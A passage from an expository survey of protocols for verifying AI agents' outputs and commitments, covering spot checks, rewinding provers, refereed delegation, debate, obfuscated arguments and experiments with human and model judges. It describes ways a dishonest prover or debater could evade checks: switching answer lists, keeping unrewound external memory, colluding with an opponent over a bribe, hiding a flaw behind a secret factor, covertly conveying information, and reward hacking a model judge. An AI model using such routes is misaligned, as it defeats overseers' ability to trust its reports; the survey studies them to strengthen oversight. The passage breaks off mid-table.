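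$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If 1% of the answers must be false, 459 checks miss them all with probability 0.99^459, which is just under 1%. That many checks are enough whether the list has a thousand answers or a billion. Reducing the risk to one in a million takes 1,375 checks. If each check takes the auditor ten minutes, 459 take about two working weeks, while 100,000 would take about eight years.

The number of checks depends heavily on ε. It falls to 44 if a lie requires 10% of the answers to be false, and rises to 4,603 if it requires only 0.1%. If one false answer in a million is enough for a lie, the verifier has to check about 990,000 of the answers to have a 99% chance of finding it.

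These protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function, but a real auditor may change her mind. If she reverses 2% of her answers when asked again, a verifier who checks 459 answers and rejects at the first mismatch would accept an honest list less than once in 10,000 attempts, since 0.98^459 is about 0.00009. The verifier would have to tolerate some mismatches, and could then catch only lies that need clearly more than 2% of the answers to be false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as partly random. It requires a similar condition, that small changes in the oracle's probabilities don't change the result's probability much, because tiny changes can add up over a long computation.

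The prover also mustn't know in advance which entries the verifier will check. This rules out a certificate that anyone could check later without making random choices. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that no such certificate can get by with few oracle questions, even for a computation that tolerates a quarter of the answers being wrong. (The theorem assumes that any random string published beforehand is much shorter than the input, and that the prover can choose the input after seeing it.)

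### Holding the prover to one list

Spot checks work only if the list stays the same throughout. Otherwise, a lying prover could use a false list to reach the result it claims, then show a true one when the verifier compares entries with the oracle. The list is too long for the verifier to prevent this by reading all of it.

If the program's questions depend only on the input, Chen and colleagues have the verifier ask for the entries she wants and check each answer with the oracle. The prover then gives a doubly efficient proof that the questions are the right ones, so the prover cannot choose between versions.

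Checking gets harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The purchasing program might first ask about each supplier's ownership, then ask about the supplier's accounts only if the auditor has doubts. Many slightly different lists of first-round answers are close enough to the truth to pass spot checks, so the prover could use one list to justify one second-round question and a different list to justify the next.

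To stop this, the prover must begin by sending a checksum of each round's list. Chen and colleagues build the checksums from error-correcting codes, so that any two different lists close to the true one have different checksums. At most one such list can then match the checksum, and the prover has to stick to it. But the checksum's length grows with the number of wrong answers the computation tolerates, which is 10,000 for a million answers and ε = 1%.

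The prover could instead send a cryptographic commitment to the list, a short sealed value that it can't later change, and open only the entries the verifier asks for. This takes the verifier much less time but gives an argument rather than a proof.

Guan and colleagues use the fact that the prover is a program. If the verifier controls the machine running the prover, she can save the prover's state and restore it later. She lets the prover work out its list without sending it, then saves a snapshot. She asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. Restoring the snapshot erases the prover's memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions.

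Taking a snapshot of the prover fixes its replies to all possible questions, just as if it had written them down. The prover can't have one list for the interactive proof and another for the spot checks, because both use the same snapshot. Questioning two separated provers has a similar effect, but it cross-checks only one answer per run, which makes a lie more likely to go undetected, a loss that rewinding avoids.

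It also needs no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues value this because AI is increasing the scrutiny of such assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

But Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A file on another server would be enough, or a second agent that remembers the earlier questions. The verifier must therefore also trust whatever isolates the prover. A company that rents its agent from a supplier may not be able to rewind it, because the agent runs on the supplier's machines.

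### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' other protocol replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. A database can satisfy this assumption because whoever holds it can extend it to a polynomial, as described above for the auditor's eight answers, and then answer questions even at points that correspond to no real entry.

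The prover cryptographically commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the program's questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. If the answers are right, F(*z*) = O(G(*z*)) at every point *z*. If even one is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a small share of the points in a large field. The verifier picks a random point *u*, has the prover open F(*u*) and G(*u*), and asks the oracle one question to check that F(*u*) = O(G(*u*)).

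Barbara and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because changing one answer of a low-degree polynomial changes nearly all the others. So a company could use this method to check that none of its suppliers is on a sanctions list, if the list's publisher answers these artificial questions honestly, but it couldn't use the method for the auditor's opinions.

The table compares the resources required, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. *n* is the length of the input, *q* is the number of queries the program makes to the oracle, *D* is the number of layers in the circuit, and *S* is the circuit's size. *d* is the number of rounds of queries when queries depend on earlier answers. In the rows that contain σ, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ.

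| Method | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Messages back and forth | Prover it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks, questions depend only on the input | σ/ε | σ(ε*q*D + 1/ε + *n*) | D | Any |
| Spot checks with checksums | σ*d*/ε | σ*d*(ε*q*D + 1/ε + *n*) | *d*D | Any |
| Spot checks with a cryptographic commitment | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | A constant number | One that can't break the cryptography |
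| Spot checks with rewinding | σ/ε | σ(1/ε + *n*), after reading the program once | σ log S | Any that the verifier can fully rewind |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | *n* | log *n* | One that can't break the cryptography |

### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried rewinding on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like part of a given digit. It picks the right digit for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The program they checked runs the oracle on many such views of one image and outputs whether most of the results are yes.

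They ran it on 50 images, with between 2^8 (256) and 2^26 (about 67 million) views of each. Across that range, the median number of questions the verifier needed to keep the chance of accepting a false result below 2^−40 stayed between 74 and 80. This matches the sampling formula, because about 30% of the answers typically had to be false to change the result.

At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the program directly. With fewer than about seven million views, running it directly was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. In these tests, the researchers had computed the oracle's answers in advance, so each question took less than a nanosecond. If a person had to answer, the number of questions would matter far more than the time spent on arithmetic.

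A second test compared rewinding with a leading cryptographic proof system on an ordinary computation without an oracle. The rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting, which rewinding can use because its prover gets only one attempt at a forgery per run, whereas a prover that works alone can retry without limit.

The digit experiment is better evidence of how much work the protocol takes than of how useful it is. Guan and colleagues selected images on which the program was robust, and they point out that for a simple majority vote the verifier could have polled about as many random views herself, without a prover. She needs the protocol only when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the program in this experiment did neither. They also assumed that saving and restoring the prover takes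 no resources, which wouldn't be true for a large model. The runs used honest provers, so the evidence that a dishonest prover would fail comes from the theorem rather than the experiment.

### "Almost always" and "not even once"

The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues are about checking the outputs of AI systems and don't discuss commitments. But it seems fair to infer from their theorems that spot checks suit commitments of the form "almost always" but not those of the form "not even once". If one bad choice breaks a commitment, a single answer from the auditor can change the result from kept to broken. The computation is then not robust, which is the situation that Barbara and colleagues' proof exploits.

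Suppose the agent has chosen 5,000 suppliers. If the auditor would reject more than 1% of them, 459 random checks will almost certainly find at least one of those. If she would reject exactly one, the same number of checks has only about a 9% chance of finding it, and she would have to check 4,950 suppliers to have a 99% chance. So if 459 checks find nothing wrong, the company has good evidence that nearly all its suppliers are acceptable, but very little evidence that all of them are.

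An honest agent can also fail the checks. Even if only 25 of the 5,000 suppliers (0.5%) are unsuitable, the checks will find at least one about nine times in ten. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how many failures it will allow, and set the error rate it wants to catch some way above the rate it considers acceptable.

Counting suppliers also gives every mistake equal weight, and an agent that meant to cheat only once would presumably choose a case that mattered. The company can instead sample individual pounds of spending, so that a supplier that receives a tenth of the budget has a one-in-ten chance of being selected in each draw. A clean result suggests that nearly all the money went to acceptable suppliers, but it is weak evidence against a single small bribe. The same problem affects commitment (d), to keep no copy of customer data, because one surviving copy would break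 it.

For (c), the company may be willing to accept "almost always". It still has to write down which questions go to the auditor and how her answers lead to a decision, because the protocols assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the means to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what she could do without such a description, when the agent is doing a task that nobody else knows how to do.

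## Does a second strong agent help the verifier?

Suppose a company has two agents run the same program on the same input, and they report different results. The program takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, so the company can't rerun it. Instead it asks each agent for the program's state after 2^39 steps. If the two states match, their runs first differ in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. The company then asks about the middle of that half. Each round halves the part in dispute, so after 40 rounds there is one step left, where the agents agree about the state before it but not the state after it. The company runs that step itself and learns which agent is wrong.

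In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum develop this approach for clients that rent untrusted servers. A program's state can fill gigabytes, so the servers send short fingerprints of it, computed with a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Because the method's security depends on that hash function, it is an argument rather than a proof. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype, Quin, which referees disputes about ordinary Windows programs, and tried it on commercial cloud servers.

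The client can use any number of servers, and one honest server is enough, even if the others outnumber it. If nine servers give the same false result and a tenth gives the true one, the tenth wins its dispute with each of the others.

The method needs a deterministic program, a client that knows the program and the input and can carry out a single step, and one honest server. The loser of a dispute is certainly wrong, but the winner may be wrong too, and if all the servers report the same false result, no dispute arises.

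Halving doesn't need a formula, so it also works when the program consults an oracle. If the disputed step is a question to the auditor about one supplier, the company asks her that question. This also defeats the cheat in Barbara and colleagues' impossibility proof, because an honest opponent that knows the right answers can show the company which answer the lying prover changed.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more general contest. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. A debate can be short because it follows only the line of argument that the two sides consider decisive. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether an expert's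 opening move is good but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, they replace the judge with a polynomial-time program H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. If *q* is the question and the debaters take turns choosing statements *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on, the first debater can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

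In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has a further statement, and so on until the judge approves. Every question in PSPACE can take this form, so with optimal play the judge gets all of them right. Debate can't decide questions outside PSPACE, for the same reason that a single prover can't, so both cover exactly PSPACE.

For example, if a payment controller has 100 bits of memory and runs for 2^100 steps, the debaters can settle a dispute about its final state in 100 rounds of halving. They don't need fingerprints because each state is only 100 bits long.

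The opponent makes the verifier's job simpler. The verifier makes no random choices and never evaluates a polynomial at points that don't correspond to a real invoice. She applies H once, at the end, to ordinary statements. H can include a question to the auditor, so the result relativises, as Chen and colleagues point out, whereas Shamir's doesn't. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem a debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which she inspects only on the order of log *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

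Debate also shifts the hard work from the prover to the opponent. In sum-check, an honest prover may have to do an infeasible count to show that no invoice triggers an unsigned payment. In a debate, the prover only has to make the claim, and the opponent has to name an invoice that refutes it. If the opponent names one, the verifier runs the program on it. But she now relies on the opponent to find a bad invoice if there is one, and that search can be just as hard as the count.

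A verifier who can talk to each side in private can do more. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with 1997 protocols that settle PSPACE questions in fewer rounds than a single prover needs. With many rounds of private conversation, the method covers every question that a computer can answer in exponential time. However, these protocols use sum-check-style algebra, so they don't carry over to human judges. Human judges can use cross-examination, a variant of debate in which a debater can question separate copies of the other that can't coordinate their answers. It extends debate to NEXP, the class that two separated provers can reach.

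### Debaters with limited computing power

No real debater has unlimited power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* asks what the verifier can check if the honest side has only feasible computing time. Its simplest protocol has three moves:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the computation, including the answers it expects the auditor to give.
2. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong.
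3. The verifier checks that step, asking the auditor at most one question.

For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs time on the order of T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of questions to the auditor doesn't grow with T.

Real auditors are less consistent than this assumes, so the paper also has a protocol for oracles whose answers are partly random. The first debater states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that the auditor would object to a certain supplier. The computation needs a definite answer, so the debaters draw one together. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point, which is random as long as one side is honest. If the result is at most 3/4, the computation continues as if the auditor had objected. The opponent can stop at any step and dispute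 the stated probability. The verifier then puts that question to human judges many times and compares the share of objections with the debater's figure.

To keep small errors in these probabilities from adding up, the theorem requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if each oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human answers then grows with K² rather than T, so the protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than √T. Every program of T steps meets the condition with K of about T, but that K is too large to save work.

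The number of human answers can be large even though it doesn't grow. With the constants in the published protocol, the verifier needs about 20 million human answers even at K = 1, because it has to measure a probability to within 1/600. Better constants might reduce this number, but the theorem mainly shows how the work grows.

Another limitation is that the first debater must write out an argument in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post, points out that an AI system may reach its answer through learned shortcuts that no person can judge. Spelling these out might take more steps than even the AI system could produce. Outlining the argument and expanding only the part that the opponent disputes would take far less work.

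### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose the first debater breaks its claim into parts and the opponent picks one part to attack. The first debater breaks that part into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the verifier can judge what is left. An honest opponent wins if it can recognise the false part every time. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how an opponent can know that the claim is false but be unable to identify the false part, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

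*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers, and the same trick could hide a fault in a payment controller. Let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Invoice reference numbers run from 2 to the square root of N, and the controller skips the signature check if the reference number divides N exactly, which only the smaller prime does.

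The supplier's agent claims that no invoice triggers an unsigned payment. It splits this into two claims, one for the lower half of the range of reference numbers and one for the upper half. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, so the opponent knows that one of the two claims is false, but it can't tell which. To pick the false half in each of about 1,000 rounds, it would have to find a factor of N, and nobody knows how to do that for numbers of this size. If it guesses, it almost certainly ends up attacking a true claim and losing.

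Here the verifier could run the quick test herself. In most long arguments she has no such test, and the opponent can only tell her that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step she checks is correct, so she can't tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. Building an obfuscated argument doesn't require a cryptographer either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

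### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The main theorem in the first version of their paper contained an error, and the 2026 version corrects it by redefining stability. One side, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

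1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator states its probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few parts, from which an agreed rule derives the answer.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
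4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses one part, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that part as the claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the new figure.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator knows that one part is false and treats each as equally likely to be it, so it assigns each part a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the whole claim being certainly false, as the estimator judged at the start. Whichever part the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If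 the prover uses the same kind of argument in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, even though nobody has found the false part.

An honest prover can face the same estimates. Even if all ten parts of its argument are true and the conclusion needs every one, the estimator can say that one is false by giving each part a probability of 0.9, which is off by only 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be ρ-stable. This means that if each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten parts has ρ = 10. The parties set ρ beforehand, and a true argument that needs a larger ρ may lose.

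With a stable argument and *d* rounds of breaking down, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Against any prover strategy, some estimator with moderately more computing power keeps the average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. Only this second bound protects the verifier from false claims, and it holds even when the argument is unstable.

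With ρ = 4 and *d* = 10, the difference between honesty and dishonesty is at most about one part in four million. The estimator's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each round, and for ten parts that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is useful for training a model but less useful to a company that wants to know whether one agent will keep one commitment.

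In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the formal work but wrote that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a verifier could already protect herself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

### How sensitive an argument is to its parts

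*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler procedure, and its guarantee holds for each question separately. The first debater breaks its claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same measurement, and the debate continues with that part. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining part.

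To measure sensitivity, the opponent gives each part *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Consider every set B of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every such } B$$

Take the claim that a majority of 99 auditors would approve a supplier.

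- If the first debater says that 66 would approve, at least 17 of those answers must be false for the claim to fail. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.
- If it says that 50 would approve, one false answer is enough to reverse the result. Each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.
- If the claim is instead that all 99 would approve, the sensitivity is 99.

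Whenever the conclusion is false, the false answers form one of the sets B. They have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* rounds, the chance of ending on a false statement that a person can judge is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of 99 parts each, this bound is 1/64. If the verifier repeats the debate 293 times, she has a 99% chance of catching a lie. This takes 293 human judgements, while the complete argument has 970,299 statements at the bottom level.

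Li and colleagues also prove that no one can do much better. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, and the opponent and the verifier can learn about human judgements only by asking for them, then the two together need on the order of ρ^*d* questions to decide reliably whether the conclusion holds. The proof assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different. The count includes questions that the opponent answers by predicting the auditor, so the limit also applies to the three-move protocol above. The verifier asks only one question in that protocol, but the opponent may have to go through every step to find the one the verifier should ask about.

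In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest opponent calculates weights and picks at random, so it doesn't need to know which parts are false. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, it seems the company could use an ordinary program instead of a second agent. The result would resemble the single-prover spot checks that Chen and colleagues designed for robust computations. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, in which all the parts have equal weight. A strong opponent helps most when the argument is fragile, but in that case it has to be able to find the flaw.

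### Choosing between two models

Two provers can also help a company choose between two agents. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a verifier who wants the more accurate of two models but has the resources to check only a few of their predictions. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and each check requires making the proteins and imaging them.

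Suppose the company wants to choose the purchasing agent that agrees with the auditor more often. It draws a sample of cases and asks both provers what the auditor would say about each. Where they agree, it accepts their answer. If they disagree anywhere, it asks the auditor about only one of the disputed cases. The prover that gets this case wrong can't be the honest one, so the company accepts the other's answers on the rest.

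Random samples don't help much if both models are nearly perfect, because the samples rarely include a case where the models differ. In that case, Canetti and colleagues have the provers supply random cases on which the models disagree, and they give the verifier a way to check that the selection is fair. She still asks one question about the truth. In the basic setting, where all inputs count equally, the model she picks has an error rate at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε > 0 she chooses. With one prover, she would need the truth about almost every possible input.

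However, if the provers can only query the models, a method that works for all models takes them exponential time in the worst case. The verifier also learns only which model is better, so both models may still be bad.

### Is one of the provers honest?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems with the right incentives, and that one of the systems must be truthful. They doubt that these conditions are realistic and worry most about truthfulness.

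Debate's defenders can reply that they aim to produce truthfulness, rather than simply assume it, by rewarding each side for exposing the other. In refereed delegation, *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) considers two provers that each maximise their own payoff, so neither has to be honest by nature. Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols already run in applications where provers have an incentive to tell the truth. Li and colleagues prove that in their game honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, provided an honest first debater can find an argument with low enough sensitivity.

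These incentives cover only the payoffs inside the debate. If the supplier's agent gains £1 million from a false verdict and the opponent earns £1,000 for exposing it, both do better if the opponent agrees to lose on purpose and they share the money. Two copies of one model might let a false claim stand without a bribe, since they could share a blind spot or a goal. To rely on the debate, the company has to control what each side can gain outside it, and it has reason to get its two agents from different suppliers.

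Doubly efficient debate gives the defenders a better answer to the objection about equal ability, because the honest side wins with feasible computing time even if the other side's power is unlimited. But the honest side must be able to predict human judgements accurately, and someone must write out the whole argument. If the debaters expand only parts of it, ability matters again, as the hidden factor of N shows.

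Chen and colleagues' spot checks don't need an honest prover, but they fail where a single wrong answer would change the result. A capable, honest opponent can still help in those cases. The company therefore has to decide whether it trusts the argument to withstand a wrong answer more than it trusts the opponent to be capable and honest.

Irving and colleagues based debate on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and experiments with human and model judges provide some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists other requirements, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and guarantees that training explores the strategies that matter.

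A verifier may reach the right answer in a debate and still come away with beliefs that a debater chose for her. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose which true things to say, how to frame them and in what order, for a purpose unrelated to the question. Using a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, the paper shows that a debater can convey information about something else while remaining likely to win, and that small amounts of it can add up over many rounds. It proposes an extra consistency check that limits this but doesn't eliminate it.

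### Debating the payment agent's commitments

For (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature, the opponent looks for an invoice that makes the program break the rule. One such invoice proves that the program doesn't always follow it. If a capable opponent searches hard and finds none, the company has some evidence that the rule will hold, but the search would miss a fault like the one hidden behind N.

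If there is a deadline, debate can treat (b), to answer every complaint, in the same way, because the opponent can describe a situation in which the deadline passes without an answer. If there is no deadline but the program's memory is limited, the opponent can try to show that the program can return to an earlier state with the complaint still unanswered, since it could then repeat this loop forever.

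Debate suits commitment (c), to choose suppliers that a fair auditor would approve, better than it suits the other three. Spot checks would probably miss a single unsuitable supplier among thousands, but an opponent that knows the auditor's standards and has studied the suppliers can name it, and the auditor then has to check only that supplier's file. The company still has to trust the opponent to look and to report what it finds.

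An opponent helps with commitment (d), to keep no copy of customer data, only if it can inspect the places where a copy might be. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. The same problem arises when a copy is on a server that neither the opponent nor the company can inspect.

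## How well do people and language models do as verifiers?

When two agents debate whether a supplier is acceptable, they narrow the dispute to one question, and the auditor answers it. The theorems assume that her answer is correct and that the verifier follows the protocol without mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people and language models perform both roles.

In these experiments, a researcher takes a question with a known answer, has an AI system argue about it in front of a judge, and scores the judge. They don't test commitments about future behaviour. Some of the findings should still apply to commitments, because checking one often requires somebody to judge an argument. A person who is persuaded by a confident but wrong argument about medicine may well be persuaded by one about suppliers. The scores don't carry over, because they are averages over questions the researchers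 chose, whereas an agent that meant to break a commitment would look for the case its verifier handles worst. Also, a judge who is right about what a program does today still doesn't know whether the same program will run later.

### People as judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people and models judged arguments about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. Debate helped, and human judges did better than model judges under every protocol. But some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage.

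Later experiments used judges who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the debaters and consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. In 140 consultancies, the single advocate argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge was still right afterwards in only 49.3% of them.

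*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

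Debate again beat a lone advocate, but the judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Their confidence gave some indication of accuracy, as 74% of those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 were right. When Carro and colleagues combined answers into group votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

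A person who questions an AI system can do worse than one who copies its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so a person who copied them would have scored 75%. People were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% of the time after questioning the model.

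A verifier who defers to the model accepts all of its wrong answers. Showing people arguments for both answers beforehand helped on the questions the model got wrong, but did not help significantly overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy with a baseline in which the judge model answers alone. Debate did better than consultancy, but it was little better than the baseline when nothing was hidden from the judge.

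Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so the debates gave them little new information.

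Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than in the same setup without the critic, on a scale that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

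In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and adding it made no difference to the score. However, once a critic took part, these judges checked the solution themselves less often, by tens of percentage points, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairings are few, but a company could run the same test before relying on a critic, to see whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge still checks the solution. It may not need a long debate, since further rounds of rebuttal after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

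A judge's weaknesses matter more when its verdicts are used to train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes models trained on mathematics problems with a model judge supplying the reward. A model trained alone learned to please the judge instead of solving the problems, and training with debate reduced this effect.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

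In the classical protocols, a mathematician decides what the verifier asks. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the prover and verifier together, so that the verifier learns what to ask from examples with known answers. They prove that the best outcomes of a suitable training game correspond to valid interactive proofs. This result requires the verifier to minimise its error on the worst possible input, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error.

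In one experiment, verifiers too weak to solve the graph problem alone learned to do so with the prover's help, on graphs of about ten points each. In a harder test, GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their descriptions. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, although a different training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

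Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number. It is closer to a measure of soundness than average accuracy is, because a dishonest prover could keep submitting exactly those programs. But ten attempts with a prover trained in the experiment are weak evidence of what a cleverer prover could do, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety.

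### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which keep the guarantee by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary program and proves that it is sound. The prover has to give an answer and then prove to the verifier that the answer is correct.

A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can answer 21 and add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number that divides both numbers also divides 21, so no larger common divisor exists.

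Gozon and Tian (2026), in *Self-Proving LLMs*, set out two guarantees. Suppose the model convinces the verifier on a fraction 1 − ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and the verifier accepts any particular wrong answer with probability at most δ. Then

$$\Pr[\text{the model's answer is correct}]\ge 1-\varepsilon-\delta$$

If a model proves 95% of its answers to a verifier with δ = 1%, at least 94% of its answers are correct. The 94% figure is an average and may not hold if the questions change, but the bound δ applies to every question. On unfamiliar questions the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer is still at most 1%.

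The method works only for questions that have an exact right answer and for which someone can write a sound verifier. Gozon and Tian list ambiguous natural-language questions as an open problem, and note that the proofs behind IP = PSPACE consist of polynomial arithmetic, which looks nothing like the text that language models learn from. A self-proving model could show, for example, that it added up an invoice correctly, but not that a fair auditor would approve of the supplier.

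### The effective verifier

When there is no exact verifier, one model can still question another, and researchers can test whether the answers that survive are more reliable. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into three to five small claims. The verifier challenges the weakest claim, and after some rounds it accepts or rejects the answer. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder and covers more fields.

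| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
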